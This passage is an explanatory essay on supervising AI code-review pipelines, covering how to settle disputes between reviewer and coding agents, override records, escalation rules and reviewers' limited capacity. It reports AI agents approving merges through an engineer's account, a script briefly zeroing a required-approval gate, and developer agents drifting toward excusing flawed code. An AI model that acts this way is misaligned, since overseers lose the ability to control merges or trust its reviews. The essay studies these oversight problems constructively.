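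Some judgements can be turned into tests, which moves them into the first row of the table. A reviewer that suspects a leak, for example, can often write a test for it, and the gate can then run that test on every later version. As a milder requirement, a project can instruct Anthropic's reviewer to report a claim about the code's behaviour only if it cites the supporting file and line. The citation gives the coding agent, or whoever has to settle the dispute, something specific to check, though it doesn't prove that the finding is right.

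## Who should settle a dispute, and how can people supervise overrides?

Suppose the merge gate has blocked the invoice endpoint and the coding agent objects. It claims that another part of the server already checks who owns each invoice, but the reviewer stands by its finding. The coding agent can't settle the dispute itself, because then the reviewer's verdict wouldn't bind it.

A test should settle the dispute if anyone can write one. If not, a third agent can look for code that proves one side right, and a person should decide any dispute that remains. A panel of models is less useful than it sounds because its members tend to make the same mistakes. The evidence comes from practitioners' accounts, experiments with models as judges, and observational studies of human reviewers, and none of it compares all four methods on the same disputes.

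| Method | What it costs | What it can decide | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing test | Some model time and a working copy of the program | Whether the program does what the finding claims | The test measures the wrong thing or misses the input that triggers the fault |
| Third agent | Another model's work on each finding | Whether code elsewhere answers the finding | It shares the other agents' mistakes or favours one side |
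| Panel | One more judgement for each member | The same questions as a third agent | Its members make the same mistakes, or split evenly |
| Person | Minutes or hours of work, and often a wait | What the company wants and which risks it accepts | The person approves without looking closely |

### A test that reproduces the fault

A false alarm about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows why a test should come first. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for security faults with AI agents. Ten agents, including an arbiter from a more capable class of model, agreed that OpenSSL's responses to altered messages would help an attacker decrypt them. A separate agent that hadn't seen their discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker couldn't have told them apart. The ten agents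 all made the same false assumption about what happens after decryption.

A fair test doesn't change the disputed code. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tests to expose planted bugs, doesn't count a test if the agent has edited the program or its build settings. The test must also fail for the right reason. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns bug reports into tests and accepts a failing test only if the failure matches the report. In the invoice dispute, a test that fails because its second customer doesn't exist isn't evidence of a leak.

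A test can seem to confirm a flaw without detecting one, and a passing test clears the code only for the case it runs. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a test seemed to confirm a leak but had detected its own calculation instead of the library's. With the image-colour library lcms2, agents unanimously dismissed a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require at least 174 megabytes of data, which an attacker couldn't plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to look for other ways to trigger the flaw, did it with 4.8 kilobytes.

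Agarwal spent about $250 on the campaign, not counting labour. He worked alone and changed the method as he went, so these cases are better evidence of how agents go wrong than of how often they do.

### A third agent

Some disputes depend on code that the reviewer didn't read. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review*, an undated account of a system used on more than 500 pull requests, describes a way to handle them. The system passes each finding to a "developer agent", which is instructed to defend the code with evidence and answers VALID, INVALID or AMBIGUOUS. To answer INVALID, it must cite specific code that disproves the finding. An AMBIGUOUS answer sends the question to a person.

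In one pull request, a reviewer reported that a component was unused, and the developer agent found two places outside the change that used it. In the invoice dispute, the third agent would look for the ownership check that the coding agent says exists. The block should stay unless the third agent can point to the line that refutes the reviewer's finding.

The account breaks down the 112 findings from nine consecutive pull requests. The developer agents upheld 101, dismissed 8 (about 7%) and escalated 3 (2.7%). All the figures are the author's own. The account calls the 7% a false positive rate, but it is only the share of findings that the developer agents dismissed. That share leaves out false findings that the agents failed to disprove and includes any real ones that they wrongly dismissed. The number of false findings that still reached developers is unknown.

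A typical review costs $0.50 to $3.00 and takes eight to ten minutes if it includes a debate. The author worries about a "defense lawyer" problem, in which developer agents become too good at finding technical excuses. The system therefore tracks how often each agent dismisses findings, and doesn't let developer agents dismiss findings from specialist reviewers that cover the whole codebase, such as the security reviewer. But all the agents run on the same base model, so they may make the same mistake even when given opposing instructions.

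The dispute should also finish before anyone edits the code. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a reviewer and a critic argue in text until they agree on a review, and the main agent makes changes only after that. The code passes only if the reviewer finds nothing on its first pass and the critic agrees at once. Any discussion leads to another round, even if the critic has shown that the only finding was false. This strictness might suit code that controls access to customers' data, but it would waste time on most other changes.

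### A panel

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten language models made the same mistakes when judging. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same result, where *n* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation:

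effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, twenty judges would be equivalent to about 4.0 independent judges, and no panel could be equivalent to more than 4.8. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model did better than the whole panel.

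A panel also needs a rule for ties. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had four models judge conversations in which AI agents handled airline and retail tasks. The judges split two to two on 27% of the conversations. Counting ties as acceptances exaggerated the gap between two agents on the retail tasks by 8.3 percentage points, while counting them as rejections produced an error of only 0.5 points. The paper didn't cover code review, but a tie over a blocked change should leave the block in place, since the panel hasn't reached a decision.

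### A person

Some disputes are about product decisions rather than facts. This was true of all three findings that the developer agents escalated. In the invoice example, no test can show whether the company wants accountants to download their clients' invoices.

A person can settle a dispute quickly if the pipeline presents it well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that checking a change must take less effort than accepting it uncritically. The pipeline should present a specific question, such as "Should an accountant be able to download a client's invoices?", which might take a minute to answer, instead of "Is this pull request safe?", which could take all afternoon. It should also show the reviewer's finding, the coding agent's objection and any test results next to the question.

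People may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written pull requests in public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, while the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between each person's first tenth of reviews and their last tenth.

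Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would also approve more of it and comment less.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) gives an example of what a person can add. Manji leads engineering at Bashi AI, a small financial software company whose staff direct many coding agents. One of its engineers ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although the automated checks had passed. That engineer and a colleague both said review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code they were reading.

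### When should the agents stop arguing?

More discussion doesn't necessarily bring agreement closer. Zhong and colleagues found that when a person reviewed an agent's code, 19.1% of conversations ended with a related change after the person had answered the agent once, compared with 7.2% after another exchange. The longer conversations may just have been about harder problems, but agents in a pipeline still need a point at which they stop and ask for help.

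Contrast Security, whose own review loop used up its rounds with a known bypass still open, proposes two signs that a loop is stuck. If the number of blocking findings hasn't fallen since the previous round, the run should go to a person. If the same finding appears in two consecutive rounds, that finding is stuck, even if the others are going away. Here is an invented series for the invoicing service:

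| Round | Blocking findings | Is the invoice leak one of them? | What the test shows |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Yes | Nothing to compare yet |
| 2 | 4 | Yes | The leak is stuck |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | The leak is still stuck |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | The whole run is stuck |

The most serious fault, the leak, is still unfixed after the first three rounds, even though the total falls. A team that watched only the total would wait until round 4 to ask for help. With both rules, a person could look at the leak after round 2 while the agents kept working on the other findings.

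The test can miss a fault that comes and goes. If the leak disappeared in round 2 and returned in round 3, it wouldn't have appeared in consecutive rounds, and the total would still be falling. The orchestrator should therefore keep a record of every blocking finding and escalate any that returns. It also has to recognise the same fault when two reviewers describe it differently.

The rule about totals can be too strict, because a good repair might expose two faults that the original fault had hidden. In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) propose a looser version that requires the amount of unfinished work to fall at least once within a chosen number of steps. With a limit of two rounds, the run in the table would get one more attempt. They haven't published an experiment that shows how many steps to allow, so a team would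 have to choose the number from its own past runs.

### What an override record should hold

Whoever settles the dispute, the pipeline should keep a record if the change goes ahead despite a blocking finding. Without one, nobody can later tell a considered decision from a mistake. Bashi AI had this problem while preparing for a security audit. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into its main branch (excluding those by an automated updating tool) had an approval from an account other than the author's. On 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Some of those approvals passed on his decisions and others were left to the agents, but he kept no record of which were which.

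GitHub records which account approved a pull request, which version of the code it approved and when, but not who made the decision. An approval can also hide a disagreement. One of the company's engineers approved two pull requests on condition that someone fixed a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and the pull requests merged without the fix. Manji concludes that reviewers should put conditions in a request for changes.

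An override record for the invoicing service might look like this:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Finding | An accountant's account can download a client's invoice. The reviewer's full wording is attached |
| Version | The exact commit that the reviewer inspected and the gate merged |
| Who lifted the block | The head of product, using an account that no agent can use |
| Reason | The company lets accountants see the invoices of clients who have appointed them |
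| Evidence | The written policy, and a test in which an accountant without an appointment gets an error |
| Later outcome | Blank at first, then right, wrong or unclear after a check 90 days later |

The third field depends on how the company manages its accounts. Manji points out that a decision record isn't independent evidence if the agent can write it. He recommends giving agents their own identities and counting only approvals from people.

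Changes to the gate itself need records too. On 29 September, one of the company's scripts set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Someone who checked only the gate's current settings afterwards would have seen nothing unusual.

In August 2026, GitHub introduced reasons for closing a Copilot comment, which are a partial example of such a record. Someone who chooses "Incorrect" disputes the finding, while "Won't fix" can mean that the team accepts the risk, plans to deal with it later or doesn't think it matters. Choosing "Addressed" is a claim that the problem has been fixed. Closing a comment with one of these labels is more useful than closing it without a reason, but a company that wants to audit its overrides would also have to record the evidence for each decision and whether it turned out well.

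### Three measures of whether overrides work

With such records, a team can calculate three rates:

override rate = blocking findings overridden ÷ all blocking findings

wrong-override rate = overrides later shown wrong ÷ all overrides

wrong-block rate = upheld blocks later shown wrong ÷ all upheld blocks

An upheld block is one that nobody overrode. Suppose the invoicing company's reviewer raised 200 blocking findings in three months, and people overrode 40 of them. Four of the overrides led to incidents that customers noticed. The team also checked a random 12 of the other 36 overrides and a random 40 of the 160 upheld blocks:

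| Measure | What the team found | Estimate |
|---|---|---:|
| Override rate | 40 of 200 findings | 20% |
| Wrong-override rate | 4 incidents, plus 2 mistakes among the 12 quiet overrides checked | 25% |
| Wrong-block rate | 6 mistakes among the 40 upheld blocks checked | 15% |

For the second row, 2 mistakes in 12 suggests about 6 among all 36 quiet overrides. Adding the four incidents gives about 10 wrong overrides out of 40. A team that counted only the incidents would have reported 4 out of 40, or 10%.

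This is why the sample must include overrides that caused no visible trouble. The invoice leak could go unnoticed for a year if no customer changed the number in the address, or if someone did and kept quiet. Security faults often go unnoticed, so a sample drawn only from incidents would miss many of them. The estimate is still rough, since a 95% interval around 2 in 12 runs from about 2% to 48%. To narrow it, the company would need to check more overrides or combine several quarters.

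The rates need to be read together. A low override rate might mean that the reviewer is usually right, that people are afraid to overrule it, or that the coding agent changes good code to satisfy false findings. The wrong-block rate helps distinguish these cases. If it is high and overrides are rare, the reviewer is probably blocking too much. If many overrides turn out to be wrong, the company should look at who is lifting blocks and why.

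The person who checks an override shouldn't be the one who approved it. The adversarial review system does this to a limited extent by having people check about 10% of the developer agents' dismissals each week. They should sample upheld findings just as regularly, because checking dismissals won't catch a false finding that both agents accept.

### Can people keep up with the agents?

All of this assumes that the people who lift blocks and check overrides understand what they are reviewing. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, January 2026) argues that they no longer do once agents produce changes faster than people can check them.

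They distinguish authority, the formal right to approve a change, from capacity, the ability to understand it well enough in the time available to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a change goes ahead and nobody has both. If the number of changes that need approval each day is no greater than the number a reviewer can properly understand, the reviewer can base approval on understanding. When far more changes need approval, the reviewer still signs off but comes to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as passing automated tests.

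Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day and needs 40 minutes to understand a change. She can review six changes a day. If the agents produce 60, she has four minutes for each, which is too short to understand a change however diligent she is.

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that more automated checks make the problem worse, because they give a busy reviewer more reasons not to read the code. This is the least convincing step in their argument. A test that catches the invoice leak before review leaves the reviewer more time for other questions, though whether people would use that time to read code more carefully is an empirical question.

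The paper is conceptual and has no data. It doesn't estimate how far *G* must exceed *H* before review becomes a formality. Its conclusion follows largely from its assumptions, including that each change needs an individual's approval, that nobody is responsible for batches of changes, and that the organisation values speed over careful checking.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the contributors who merged the most pull requests, at least 300 in a quarter, had human reviews on fewer than 30% of them. Anthropic reports that its merges per day have grown more than tenfold.

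But these figures only count reviews and don't measure how well reviewers understood the code. At the company with the mandate, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others, which doesn't suggest that the remaining reviewers had stopped reading.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that agents approve routine work and that people handle high-risk changes, new designs, code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable, and cases in which the agents are uncertain. This would reduce *G*, and Romanchuk and Bondar already exclude low-stakes, reversible decisions from their argument, but two difficulties remain.

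Even a low escalation rate can create a lot of work for people. In its detailed sample, the adversarial review system escalated 2.7% of findings, which meant three questions for a person in nine pull requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week. At one question for every three pull requests, people would have to answer over 430 questions a week. If each took ten minutes, that would be about 72 hours of work, enough for two people. The rate from one team's nine pull requests may not apply to Stripe at all, but the calculation suggests that a large company could staff this work and that the workload will keep growing with the agents' output.

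The more serious problem is that agents can agree and be wrong, so their agreement isn't a good reason to leave people out, even though disagreement is a good reason to involve them. If the reviewer overlooks the invoice leak, there is no dispute, and the change never reaches a person. Agarwal's agents were unanimous about both the nonexistent OpenSSL flaw and the real lcms2 flaw.

A company could therefore decide in advance which parts of its product always need human review, such as the code that controls who can see an invoice, and have people check a random sample of the undisputed changes elsewhere. The coding agent shouldn't classify its own change as low-risk.

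Sampling doesn't settle who is responsible for the changes that nobody read. Romanchuk and Bondar see three options: slow the agents down, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or let the system approve its own work and treat its mistakes as the organisation's liability. The second option fits best with sampling. The head of engineering can't claim to have understood every merge, but she can be responsible for how often the pipeline's overrides and blocks are wrong, and can have the authority to slow the agents down when those rates rise.
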